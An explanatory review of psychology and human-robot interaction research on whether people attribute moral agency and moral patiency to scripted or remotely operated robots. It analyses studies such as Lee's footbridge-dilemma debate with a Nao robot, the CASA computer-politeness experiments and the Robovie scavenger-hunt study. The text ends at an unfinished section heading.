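# Do people attribute moral agency and moral patiency to robots they know are pre-programmed?

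## What it means to grant a robot moral agency or moral patiency

Moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong and to bear responsibility for it. Moral patiency is the status of a being that others can wrong or treat well, and therefore owe consideration. A being with either one, in fact or in someone's eyes, has moral standing. Psychologists and researchers in human-robot interaction use these terms to study how people regard machines, including pre-programmed (or scripted) robots, whose words or choices people fixed beforehand. People sometimes argue with a robot, blame it, thank it or shield it from harm even when they know it is scripted, and it is not obvious what they mean by doing so.

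Suppose a delivery robot rolls over a pedestrian's foot. A pedestrian who thinks the robot itself did wrong and should answer for it attributes moral agency to it, while one who blames the delivery company is treating the robot as faulty equipment. Or suppose a child kicks a robot vacuum cleaner and a parent steps in. The parent attributes moral patiency to the vacuum cleaner if they think the child is wronging it, but not if they are only worried about the cost of a new one.

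A being can have moral agency or moral patiency without having both. Adults can gravely wrong an infant, for example, but hardly anyone would accuse an infant of wronging them. Causing harm is also not enough to make something a moral agent. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. We do not hold the child morally responsible, because a child of three cannot yet make decisions based on moral principles. The delivery robot caused the sore foot, but it is an open question whether anyone regards it as a moral agent.

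What people attribute to a robot is also a separate question from what they ought to attribute to it. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) separates three questions: whether a robot can be a moral patient, given its properties, whether it should be one, and whether people perceive it as one. Surveys and experiments address the third. If nine in ten people said that kicking a robot wronged it, we would learn something about those people but not whether they were right.

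### Mind perception

Much of the psychology in this area rests on the idea that people grant moral standing according to mind perception, meaning the mental capacities they see in another being. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) established this framework. The study asked website visitors to compare 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey covered a single capacity. In a survey on pain, for example, respondents used a five-point scale to rate whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more able to feel it, and did the same for all 78 pairs. Other surveys covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. A total of 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

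The researchers then averaged the ratings for each character and ran a factor analysis, a technique for finding which ratings rise and fall together. The 18 capacities fell into two groups. Experience, the feeling side of the mind, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy and six others. Agency included self-control, morality, memory, planning, thought, communication and the ability to recognise emotions. Agency in this sense is a mental capacity and differs from moral agency, though the researchers argued that people infer moral agency from it.

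*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) recounts that respondents rated the robot Kismet's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, but its experience as roughly that of a dead person. By contrast, they saw an infant as full of feeling but not accountable for what it did, according to Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). Akechi and colleagues (2018) found much the same pattern for robots as the Kismet ratings showed, in a study of 33 autistic and 45 non-autistic participants. Both groups gave robots more agency than dogs or infants but about as much experience as rocks, according to the summary in Sentience Institute's *The moral consideration of artificial entities appendix*.

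Two of the personal judgments link agency and experience to morality. In one, participants chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, their answers correlated strongly with perceived agency (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match) and only weakly with perceived experience (0.22). In the other, participants chose which character it would be more painful to harm, and their answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues concluded that perceived agency goes with moral agency, and so with responsibility, and that perceived experience goes with moral patiency, and so with rights. On this account, people should be fairly ready to blame a robot like Kismet and slow to protect it.

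That prediction deserves some caution. The correlations run across 13 characters, only one of which is a robot, so they mostly reflect the ratings of the people, the animals and God. One of the seven agency capacities is "morality", so part of the correlation between agency and punishment is built into the measure. Respondents also rated Kismet only in comparison with other characters, such as a frog or an accountant, so they could rank it above the frog on deserving punishment while thinking it absurd to punish either. Researchers also disagree about the number of dimensions. Ladak and colleagues note rival models with one, three and five, although other researchers have reproduced the two-part structure for robots.

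The description of Kismet that respondents read also does not mention a program. Gray, Gray and Wegner printed it in their *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). It introduces Kismet as a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals and delivers "his own signals back" through gaze, expression and babble. Respondents may well have assumed that Kismet was programmed, but we cannot determine from the survey how that assumption affected their answers.

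### Script, remote control and general knowledge

"I know it's only programmed" can express at least three different beliefs, and they put the source of the robot's behaviour in different places.

A person talking to a robot may know that it follows a fixed script. Someone wrote the robot's lines before the conversation began and will not hear the person's replies. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) defines pre-programmed control as the robot giving every person the same response, regardless of how that person behaves.

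A person controls a remotely operated robot as it acts. If the robot insults someone, the operator has insulted them, and an angry reply may reach that operator. Thanking or blaming the robot can therefore be an indirect way of thanking or blaming a person. It is harder to explain why someone would argue with a scripted robot this way, because there is no operator to persuade.

Nearly every adult also knows that machines run on programs. This is the weakest of these beliefs, because it is equally true of a robot that recites stored lines and one that works out its answer from what it has just heard. It therefore leaves open whether anybody chose the particular sentence a robot says. It can still affect how people judge a robot. In the interviews for *Should robots be polite?*, 16 participants brought up outside control over a robot's behaviour. One of them did not think a robot could be polite,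 and suggested that perhaps the people who programmed it were.

Laboratory studies often mix these cases. In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person triggers the robot's responses while the robot appears to act on its own. The 2020 review of personality research found this method in 24 studies, compared with 10 in which the robot reacted by itself. The hidden person often follows a script. In *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017), an operator in another room controlled a small humanoid that hid its face, as if wiping away tears, when it apologised for recording an answer wrongly. The researchers had scripted everything the operator could make it do. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a street study, one researcher drove the robot while another listened to passers-by over a video call and answered them with phrases from a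 prepared set. Researchers could truthfully tell participants in either study both that a person was controlling the robot and that people had fixed its words in advance, but participants might react quite differently to the two statements.

Participants who scold a Wizard of Oz robot normally believe that it is acting independently, so their scolding is evidence of how people treat robots that seem autonomous. It is weak evidence of how people treat robots they know are scripted, unless the experiment includes disclosure, meaning that researchers tell or show participants that the robot is scripted, remotely controlled or otherwise mechanical.

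Researchers also can't assume that the deception works. In pilot tests for *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023), participants seemed to work out that someone might be controlling the robot, even after the team masked the operator's mouse clicks with random ones. The team then switched to silent rubber keys in a researcher's pocket, and the researchers pretended to be busy or distracted. After that, no participant suspected anything. If researchers don't check what participants believed about who or what controlled the robot, they may be averaging reactions to a machine with reactions to a hidden operator.

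### How researchers measure attribution

Questionnaires are the most common tool. In 2019, the communication researcher Jaime Banks published a perceived moral agency scale that directly addresses programming. HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024) describes the scale's ten items as forming two subscales, morality and dependency. The morality items cover both reasoned and intuitive morality, so they largely overlap with the 2007 survey's question about "telling right from wrong". The dependency items concern the machine's reliance on its programming or on other human control, and a high score on them counts as an absence of agency.

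That last step is debatable. A respondent could consistently believe that a robot understands right and wrong, but only because of its programming. A single total for the scale would hide whether people think dependence on a program rules out moral agency, so it is better to read the subscales separately. Someone who credits the robot with a programmed conscience would score high on both morality and dependency, while someone who regards it as an appliance would score low on morality and high on dependency.

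Banks and Bowman followed in 2023 with a scale for perceived moral patiency. HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024) prints all 18 items, three for each of six areas of moral concern:

| Area | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Care | "This robot should have its opinions considered." |
| Fairness | "This robot should be treated as an equal." |
| Authority | "This robot should be respected." |
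| Loyalty | "This robot should have a devoted protector." |
| Purity | "This robot should be protected from violent or lewd media." |
| Liberty | "This robot should be programmed to be free." |

Some items commit a respondent to much more than others. Agreeing that a robot should have advocates for equal rights is a strong claim about what people owe it, while agreeing that it "should be admired for its skills" is a weaker one, since someone might say the same of a well-made watch. The liberty item in the table presupposes that the robot has a program, so a respondent can endorse it while accepting that people determine what the robot does. None of the 18 items mentions pain, so someone could score high on the scale and still believe that the robot feels nothing.

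Other questionnaires ask directly about blame and harm. Ladak and colleagues measured moral agency by asking how much an entity would deserve to be held morally responsible for a negative outcome and how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person. The responsibility question seems to be the clearer measure, since a respondent may answer the harm question by thinking about how bad it is for a person to get hurt. For moral standing, *Interactional Morality* (Lee, 2021) included a question about how wrong it would be to steal from a robot. Respondents who picture the robot's owner could call the theft wrong without granting the robot any moral standing.

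Free descriptions let people use their own categories. Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, asked 410 adults in the United States open questions such as "How does a robot work?" before showing them a video of a real robot. For the 2021 study, Banks asked 442 people to describe how humans might treat a robot morally or immorally, partly because people often will not openly ascribe moral status to a robot, even when they judge its behaviour much as they would a human's. The participants readily imagined robots that benefited or suffered from how humans treated them, though even the kind treatment in their stories was partly utilitarian. But they had been told that the survey was about "how robots might experience the world", and the task required them to imagine somebody treating a robot well or badly, so their stories are weak evidence of what they believe about robots.

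Behaviour is harder to dismiss but also harder to interpret. Researchers can observe whether people argue with a robot, punish it, protect it or give something up for it. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* used two economic games. In a dictator game, one player decides how much money to share with a partner who has no say. In a trust game, a player hands money over in the hope that the partner will return some of it. The researchers varied how a bot looked or how a text described its mind. Perceived experience made people more generous to the bot, and perceived agency made them more trusting. This fits the 2007 survey's division between experience and agency, but being generous to a bot or trusting it is not the same as judging that it can be wronged or can do wrong.

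Talk is also a form of behaviour. Lee distinguishes discussing a robot as an "it" from addressing it as a "you", for example by asking how it is doing after it has asked the same question. This second-person treatment matters here because arguing with a robot or reproaching it means addressing it as a "you". Lee takes treating a machine as a subject to mean that people perceive it as having experiences of its own. That inference seems too quick, because Lee also observes that many people would return the robot's question out of habit, and a habit of speech need not reflect any belief about the listener.

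One person can score high on one measure and low on another because the measures test different things. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), for example, titled a paper *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, although punishment and blame both look like ways of holding a robot to account. The clearest case is the last of four studies in Gary's (2014) *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*. Gary showed 48 adults a seven-minute video of a person working with a humanoid robot named Robovie, told half of them that the robot generated its own behaviour and half that someone was controlling it remotely, and interviewed them about credit and fairness. The adults were willing to say that Robovie could be in an unfair situation, but they also said that it could not experience unfairness. A questionnaire that asked about only one of these would have recorded them as either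 granting the robot moral patiency or withholding it, depending on which it asked about.

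## The robot debate on the footbridge dilemma

A laboratory experiment in Lee's 2021 dissertation provides the most direct suggestion that people might grant a robot moral standing despite knowing about its script. Participants debated a moral dilemma with a small humanoid robot that disagreed with them whichever side they took. Lee concluded that knowing about the programming behind a robot's moral decisions "may not deter people from attributing moral agency or patiency" to it, though they might still not see it as a moral equal because it has no emotions of its own. Yet in the same chapter, Lee reports that participants denied the robot authentic moral agency and patiency.

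Lee, Ruijten and colleagues published the experiment as a conference paper in 2023 under the title *Here's Looking at You, Robot*. Its abstract is mostly about transparency and trust and omits the claim about programming.

### How the debate worked

Lee recruited 71 people, with an average age of 22, from the participant database of Eindhoven University of Technology. Fifty-nine had programming experience and 55 had interacted with a robot before, so they were better able than most people to guess how a talking robot works. People without that background may react differently.

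Each participant met a Nao, a small humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics, which introduced itself as Bender. It kept eye contact and swayed as it talked. Experimenters in another room triggered its lines from a prepared script, using the Wizard of Oz method. Bender and the participant chatted for three to five minutes about hobbies, films and the weather before the participant filled in a first questionnaire.

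Next, Bender said that it had heard a story that made it think. A runaway train is about to kill five people, and someone could stop it by pushing a bystander off a footbridge into its path. This footbridge dilemma is a variant of the trolley problem, in which flipping a switch diverts a trolley from five people towards one. Lee chose the footbridge version because brain-imaging studies had found that people react more emotionally to the thought of pushing someone than of flipping a switch. Bender's behaviour was deliberately unemotional so that the emotion would come from the situation.

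Bender asked what the participant would do, and asked again if the answer was unclear. Then it argued the opposite side, telling people who would push that "killing someone is bad and against the law", whatever the outcome, and people who would not push that "five alive is better than just one alive". It asked whether they understood its argument and had changed their minds, then thanked them. Participants then completed a second questionnaire and answered some open questions.

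Bender therefore had no position of its own on the dilemma. In the final sample, 55 people said they would not push, 13 said they would, and one gave no clear answer, so most participants heard the robot argue for killing one person to save five. Each participant heard only one side, so they could only guess that Bender would have argued the reverse if they had answered differently. Participant 16 may have guessed this, since they wrote that adopting the opposite answer is a good way to keep a discussion going.

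For 35 of the participants, a computer screen beside the robot displayed diagrams of its "mental states", with labels such as "explaining", "thinking" and "disagreeing". The other 36 had no screen. Lee intended the screen to remind participants that they were talking to a mere machine. This seems an odd way to do it, because the labels describe Bender as if it had a mind. A screen that reads "thinking" while an operator picks the next line from a script hides the script. We can therefore learn little about how people react to disclosure from comparing the two groups.

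### Ratings before and after

Participants answered the same two sets of questions after the small talk and again after the debate. In one set, they rated how far seven statements applied to Bender, from 1 ("not applicable") to 7 ("completely applicable"). The statements were that it had thoughts of its own, intentions, free will, a consciousness, desires, values and norms, and emotions. Lee combined the ratings into a single score for perceived mind. The other set covered social traits and produced scores for warmth, competence and discomfort. Two participants were excluded from the analysis, one because of an operator's mistake and the other for filling in the final questionnaire too early, which left 69.

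| Score (1 to 7) | Comparison | Averages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | Before and after the debate | 3.54 and 3.40 | .047 |
| Warmth | Before and after the debate | 4.18 and 3.52 | below .001 |
| Competence | Without and with the screen | 3.32 and 3.69 | .026 |

A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if there were none, and researchers conventionally treat a p-value below .05 as a finding. The fall in perceived mind is only just below that threshold, and it is tiny, at about 0.12 standard deviations. Lee also ran twelve tests, three on each of four scores, so one result at this level could easily turn up by chance. The competence result could easily be due to chance too.

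The evidence for the fall in warmth, roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, is much stronger. Its cause is less clear, because no comparison group kept chatting with Bender about films for the same length of time. Participants may have found Bender colder because it talked about killing someone, because it contradicted them, or because the charm of a chatty robot had worn off.

The level of the mind score seems more informative about moral standing than its small change. Both averages are below the scale's midpoint of 4, so participants leaned on average towards saying that the mental terms did not apply to Bender. But Lee does not report the seven items separately, and someone who credited Bender with intentions but no emotions could have the same score as someone who credited it with a little of each mental quality.

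The screen made no detectable difference to perceived mind. Competence ratings were higher with the screen, even though the recordings showed that participants ignored it or glanced at it very briefly. This difference did not reliably grow after the debate, so it is hard to attribute to anything the screen conveyed about Bender's moral reasoning. Perhaps a robot with a monitor beside it looks like more capable equipment.

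None of these scores measures moral agency or moral patiency. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) treats perceived mind and moral concern for a robot as separate quantities and predicts that they will correlate. Ladak and colleagues asked about moral agency directly, and their average ratings ranged from 23 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 55 for a self-driving Tesla on a 100-point scale. Lee asked about moral standing, including a question about stealing from a robot, in the dissertation's bargaining studies but not in this one.

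### What participants said about Bender

Any evidence about moral standing must therefore come from what participants said and did. Lee used their written answers to the open questions, their remarks during the debate and video from two angles, and sorted this material into the three themes of rationality, emotions and intentionality. Together, the themes describe what Lee calls the "amoralized robot", which people see as logical and intentional but also as lacking emotions and therefore incapable of being morally good or bad.

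Many participants wrote that Bender was "programmed" or was doing what a programmer wanted. They also found a rational explanation for whichever side it took. They thought it was calculating what was best for the common good when it favoured pushing, and following rules when it opposed pushing. The same script led one participant to associate Bender with duty ethics and another to associate it with utilitarianism. Participant 46, who would have pushed, wrote that this answer "went against his principles" and that Bender seemed to reason from a duty not to harm people. Participant 6 told Bender that Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, would understand it very well, but "I'd rather not be a murderer".

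Participants stopped short of attributing emotions to Bender. Participant 2 called it "calculating and without empathy". Participant 62 thought it disagreed because a robot "does not know the sense of guilt" that comes from throwing someone in front of a train. Participant 15 told Bender "you're a robot so you don't feel so much", and reasoned that this made pushing easier for it. Lee found this view among participants regardless of which side Bender had argued.

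The design may have contributed to this result. The footbridge dilemma is known for provoking emotion, and Bender showed none while discussing it. Participants who noticed this contrast were describing this robot in this conversation, and might not have mentioned emotion after a debate about something like copying homework. Lee varied a robot's emotional displays in separate experiments on blame and punishment.

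Participants were more willing to attribute intentions to Bender. Participant 38 noticed Bender turning its head upwards and thought this added "a bit of thoughtfulness" to its story. Lee suggests that people read meaning into movements that nobody had programmed to convey any. The open questions may have encouraged such readings, since participants were asked to describe how Bender "makes decisions" and why it did not agree with them. A participant who thought Bender made no decisions would have had to reject the premise of the first question.

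According to Lee, all the participants also allowed Bender an opinion of its own. Many told it "that's your opinion" or said that they had a different one. People also say "that's your opinion" to end an argument they are tired of, so the phrase doesn't necessarily show respect for a fellow moral thinker. Even when sincere, it is weak evidence that they see the robot as a moral agent. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) asked participants how much blame a human or robot assistant deserved for its advice in a trolley-like story. The study then checked their explanations for two different answers: that the assistant was only giving an opinion, and that a robot is not a proper target of blame. Having an opinion can thus be a reason for not blaming someone, and we attribute opinions to things such as newspapers without deciding whether they are moral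 agents.

Many participants paused to reflect during the debate, became confused or defended themselves at some length. Participant 46 offered to push the man and then jump after him. Only one participant changed position when Bender asked, and participant 70 ended up unsure. These reactions are some evidence that a scripted robot can make people think about a moral question, but a leaflet with the same two arguments might have done so too, and people can be persuaded by something without granting it moral standing.

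### What the participants knew

Lee's claim is about people who know that a robot's moral decisions are pre-programmed, but telling participants that Bender was reciting a script was not part of the experiment. Many inferred something like this, though their inferences differed. Participant 30 thought that everything was pre-programmed. Participant 16 suspected the Wizard of Oz method by name, and participant 66 wrote about a "wizard behind the screen". Participant 46 described a robot that reaches its answers by ethical analysis, which is very different from reciting stored lines.

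Participants who suspected an operator, or who believed Bender had an ethical reasoning program, had a reason to argue with it. Only participants who believed the lines were fixed and argued anyway fit the claim. Lee does not report how many participants held each belief, or whether participants with different beliefs treated Bender differently.

To test the claim properly, researchers would need to tell half the participants, before the debate, that Bender's lines were fixed and that it would contradict them whatever they said, and then ask all the participants about its moral standing. A particularly interesting question is whether people would still think Bender had an opinion once they learned that it would have defended the opposite one.

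### Two conflicting statements

Lee writes in the results that participants did not attribute "authentic moral agency and moral patiency" to Bender, since it lacks emotions. Three pages later, Lee writes that knowing about the programming may not deter people from attributing moral agency or patiency to robots. Lee's short summaries of the experiment elsewhere in the dissertation mention only that participants thought the robot could not be a moral agent. The later statement does not strictly contradict the results, since it is about what people may do rather than what these participants did. But it is supposed to follow from the experiment, and it is not obvious how.

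One way to reconcile them is to separate how participants saw the robot during the debate from how they saw it on later reflection. Lee hints at this distinction by writing that people who are aware of technical tricks may still grant a robot moral standing "during the interaction". Some participants' remarks are consistent with this. Participant 16 suspected an operator but still felt that the conversation was with Bender "and not with someone else". Participant 34 said afterwards that it was like really having a conversation with someone. Lee also observed that participants treated Bender as a "you" and not an "it", even when they knew about the operators.

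But much of this may be conversational habit, like asking a robot how it is after it asks how you are. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of small talk with a robot that runs on a large language model, some participants felt an "obligation" to respond to the robot. One of them, whose conversation had run to ten turns, felt guilty and explained that the robot "just kept asking questions". That sounds more like pressure to keep talking than a belief that the robot would suffer if the conversation ended. Participant 15 also addressed Bender as "you" during the debate while telling it that it had no feelings, so addressing a robot this way is compatible with denying that it has what moral standing requires.

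The conflict may also depend largely on the word "authentic". In planning the study, Lee treated a robot as "performatively equal" to a human in moral status when it reflects aloud on a dilemma and defends a position of its own. Participants might have accepted Bender as a moral debater while denying that it was really a moral agent. This would remove the conflict, but "moral agency or patiency" would then be too strong a name for what they granted. Nobody in the experiment held Bender responsible for anything, since it only said what it would do in an imaginary case. Nobody harmed or mistreated it either, so participants had no occasion to show whether they thought it could be wronged.

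Alternatively, participants may have differed in how they saw Bender. The themes describe the group as a whole, and Lee gives few counts within them. A few people may have seen something like a moral agent in Bender while most did not, in which case each statement would be true of some participants.

Participants' comments best fit the hypothesis that people withhold moral standing from a robot because it lacks feelings, not because it is programmed. Participants who called Bender programmed still attributed intentions and an opinion to it. When they explained why it lacked moral standing, they cited its lack of guilt and empathy. Lee's two statements can both be true under this hypothesis, because the robot's lack of feelings, rather than knowledge of the script, would keep people from attributing moral agency and patiency to it.

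The experiment cannot confirm this, because Bender was both scripted and unemotional for every participant. Participants may have thought that it lacked emotions because it was programmed, in which case the two reasons would not be separate. Lee quotes suggestions for what is described as "moral training", such as learning from people's answers, reading facial expressions or programming more situations and responses. If participants meant these as ways to improve Bender, at least some thought that more programming could make a robot more moral. But none of the open questions asked for improvements, and participants could equally have been guessing how Bender already worked.

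### Participant 30 and the claim about consciousness

In the same part of the chapter, Lee suggests that "consciousness" can be faked, but that "morality" is less likely to be. This idea rests largely on one remark by Participant 30, who thought that everything was pre-programmed but found the debate "much more like real conscious choices" than previous experiments with robots. The experiment gives the idea little support. The remark compares Bender with other laboratory robots, not with a human being, and the score for perceived mind, which included an item on consciousness, was below the midpoint both times.

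The comparison also uses different standards for consciousness and morality. For consciousness, Lee accepts that Bender's choices felt conscious to someone who believed they were pre-programmed. For morality, Lee relies on participants' considered judgment that a robot without feelings cannot be a moral agent. If a convincing impression is enough, Bender also faked morality fairly well, since participants justified themselves to it and one came to agree with it. If considered judgment is required, participant 30's remark does not show that Bender faked consciousness either. A fairer test would ask the same people whether Bender seemed conscious and seemed to be a moral agent, and whether they thought it really was either.

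## The view that interaction outweighs knowledge of the programming

Participant 16 suspected that somebody was operating the robot Bender but still felt that the conversation was with Bender. On one view, people normally respond this way to a machine that talks to them, because knowing about its programming affects what they say about robots on reflection but has little influence on how they treat the robot in front of them. If so, people could argue with a scripted robot, or accuse it of cheating, while still remembering that it is scripted.

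The view goes back to the 1990s, when Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues ran experiments with desktop computers. Their theory, "computers are social actors" (CASA), is that people apply the same social rules to computers as to one another.

### Politeness to a desktop computer

The best-known of these experiments, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to a computer that asks about itself, as they often are to a person who does. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) gives the example of a writer who calls to ask how you liked their book. You will probably say it was fine, but you might be less kind if someone else called to ask.

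*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure. A computer presented Stanford undergraduates with 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. It then tested them, marked their answers and praised its own teaching, with lines such as "this computer performed extremely well". The students then rated the computer on 21 adjectives, ten of them on the same computer and ten on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer rated it more positively, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 4.5 in the other group.

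The computer had no face or voice, and its text referred to it as "this computer" instead of "I". The students had used email and word processing extensively, so they knew what a computer was. Reeves and Nass report that people in such experiments respond socially even though they think doing so is unreasonable and do not believe they are doing it. If that is right, a participant who denies having treated a robot as a moral agent may be unaware of having done so. But although the theory predicts such denials, they do not support it, so it depends heavily on evidence of how people behave.

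Reeves and Nass explain the effect by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people respond automatically to social behaviour. They can override this response by deliberate thought, as when someone watching a frightening film repeats "it's only a movie", but this takes effort and makes the film's plot hard to follow. By the same reasoning, people could believe throughout a conversation that a robot is only programmed, but the belief would affect their behaviour only while they kept it in mind.

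In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Youngme Moon put more weight on habit. They argue that a cue such as language, or a role that a person usually fills, triggers a social routine so well learned that people don't stop to ask whether it fits. The two explanations lead to similar predictions for a single laboratory session, but habits, presumably unlike evolved responses, can change within a lifetime.

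### Whether people are really addressing the programmer

Perhaps people who are polite to a computer are really being polite to whoever wrote its software. Arguing with a scripted robot would then be a bit like arguing aloud with a newspaper columnist, who is a real person with opinions but cannot hear you.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested in two studies whether people respond to a computer itself or to its programmers. In the first, all the participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with the programmers. If people already think of the programmers when they use a computer, this label should make no difference, but it made a significant one. The second study replaced the programmers with a person on a network, and the label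 again made a significant difference. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer itself as an independent source.

This is decent evidence that people do not have the programmer in mind during the interaction, but it is not evidence about whom they would hold responsible afterwards. For example, a customer may complain only to a shop assistant while knowing that head office set the policy.

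The result also counts against the stronger claim that people respond socially regardless of what they know. Participants all saw the same words on the screen but responded differently depending on what they believed about the source. Similarly, Schechtman et al. found that participants in a scripted conversation did more to build a relationship with their partner when they believed it was a person rather than a computer. So people may well treat a computer socially, but they do not treat it exactly as they would treat a person.

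*The Media Equation* describes how the entertainer Shari Lewis took her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, to a hearing of the United States Congress. After Lamb Chop commented on television violence, a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with the puppet, even though everyone in the room could see that Lewis was speaking for it. Reeves and Nass take the question as a sign that a puppet is a natural conversational partner, but the senator could also have been playing along, a rival explanation that the next section discusses.

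### Robots that cheat

People can be polite to a computer without thinking it has done anything wrong. Short, Hart and colleagues studied something closer to moral agency in *No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot* (2010), in which participants played rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. The robot played fairly with some participants. With others, it either announced that it had won rounds it had lost or changed its hand gesture after seeing theirs. Participants engaged more with the robot and attributed more mental states to it when it cheated.

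They also tended to treat the two kinds of cheating differently, seeing the false announcements as a malfunction and the changed gestures as deliberate. People seem to see wrongdoing in a robot's unfair behaviour only when it looks aimed at winning.

When a robot cheats by changing its gesture, the extra movement alone might make it seem livelier. Litoiu and colleagues tested this in 2015 by having a robot change its gesture to win, lose or tie. Participants were far more likely to protest when it changed a losing gesture into a winning one, so movement alone does not explain their reactions.

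*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* compared cheating with other bad behaviour. Each of 80 participants played 30 rounds against a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or, in the control condition, stretched its hand. Participants had strong emotional reactions to all three bad behaviours, but they spoke more words to the robot only after it cheated, possibly because cheating gives people something to dispute. A player who thinks the score is wrong wants it corrected, and could tell the robot so without believing that it had a conscience.

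### Robovie and the $20 prize

The best evidence that people hold robots accountable comes from an experiment with Robovie, the humanoid robot that Gary later used to study credit and fairness. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. Forty undergraduates each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, which shook their hands, showed them a bonsai tree and complimented them. A hidden operator controlled its speech and movement, following a script.

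Robovie then acted as scorekeeper in a scavenger hunt. Participants could win $20 by identifying seven items in two minutes, and the researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to succeed. But Robovie told each participant that they had found only five and had not won. No experimenter was in the room, and Robovie then prodded participants about what had happened.

Some participants accused Robovie of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). The coding manual separates such accusations from objections that don't accuse Robovie of anything. This distinction is sensible because a person can tell a scorekeeper that it has miscounted without blaming it. But even the accusations are hard to interpret, because there was nobody else in the room to complain to.

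The interviews are more informative. In a 50-minute interview, a researcher asked each participant about Robovie, a person who did the same thing, and a vending machine that failed to give change. Kahn and colleagues found that 65% of participants attributed some moral accountability to Robovie. On average, participants held it less accountable than the person but more accountable than the vending machine. With 40 participants, the true share attributing some accountability could plausibly be anywhere from about half to just over three-quarters. "Some" accountability is also a weak standard, since it includes people who blamed Robovie slightly and its makers a great deal.

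Ackerman, in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, gives several other results from the same participants:

| What participants said or did | Share |
|---|---|
| Talked to Robovie in ways that went beyond what was socially expected | 92% |
| Believed that Robovie could think, be their friend and be forgiven | About 75% |
| Attributed some moral accountability to Robovie | 65% |
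| Thought of Robovie as conscious | 50% |
| Believed that Robovie had emotions | About 30% |

The explanation that best fitted the comments about Bender was that people withhold moral standing from a robot because it lacks feelings. The last row complicates this. If 65% of participants held Robovie accountable and only about 30% thought it had emotions, then at least a third of participants held it accountable without believing that it had emotions. People can evidently blame a robot in some way without believing that it has feelings. A lack of feelings may still rule out the "authentic" moral agency that participants denied Bender, which is more demanding than partial accountability for a wrong score. People were also judging very different behavior, since Robovie cost them money, whereas Bender only disagreed with them about an imaginary train.

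The answers are also not fully consistent. More participants thought Robovie could be forgiven than thought it was accountable, although there is normally nothing to forgive unless someone has done wrong. Participants may have been forming their views during the interview. Half of them placed Robovie somewhere between a technology and a human being, and people who have only just started using such a category probably have no settled view of what it implies.

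### Eye contact, timing and attributed intention

People who accuse a robot of lying must think that it meant to mislead them. Agnieszka Wykowska's laboratory at the Italian Institute of Technology has studied when people see intentions in a robot, often using iCub, a child-sized humanoid. *Belief in Sharing the Same Phenomenological Experience* (Marchesi et al., 2022) describes three experiments in which a total of 119 people watched short videos alongside iCub. Before and after watching, participants looked at pictures of the robot in various situations and chose between a mechanical explanation of its behaviour and one that involved intentions.

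In two of the experiments, iCub greeted participants, asked their names, kept eye contact and reacted to the videos with sounds of sadness, awe or happiness. In the other, it made no eye contact, talked about its calibration and responded to the videos with beeps and repetitive movements. Participants chose more intentional explanations after watching the videos with the sociable iCub, but not after watching with the machine-like one. This supports the view that a robot's behaviour in person can change what people think of it. But the two versions differed in many ways, so it is unclear how much eye contact contributed, if at all.

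Wykowska's group also found an effect that is hard to explain as politeness toward the robot, because participants were rating themselves. Ciardo et al. (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, asked people how much control they felt over the outcome of a task. After acting successfully, participants felt less in control if a robot could also have acted, even though it had not, than if they were working alone. A human partner reduced their sense of control about as much as the robot did, but an air pump that influenced the task in the same way, only passively, had no such effect. However, people can see a robot as able to act without seeing it as able to do wrong.

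Gary tried to separate the effects of speech, movement and gaze. In a study of 240 adults who watched a four-minute video of a person working with the robot Robovie, participants attributed more psychological agency to the robot when it generated its own speech. Gary singles out speech as the behaviour that mattered, which suggests that people care about the source of a robot's words, and may care about it more than what controls the robot's gaze. However, the participants were watching someone else's conversation, and the view discussed here concerns people who interact with the robot themselves.

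The timing of a robot's lines may matter as much as the words. Robovie's lines were all written in advance, but a human operator decided when it should speak. After Robovie asked participants how they were, the operator was supposed to wait for an answer, and to have Robovie thank them for asking only if they returned the question. A recording with no operator would thank people who had not asked and talk over people who had. People might then lose the illusion that someone is listening, so Wizard of Oz experiments may overstate how socially people would treat a robot that really did run through a fixed script.

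### Judging this robot and judging robots in general

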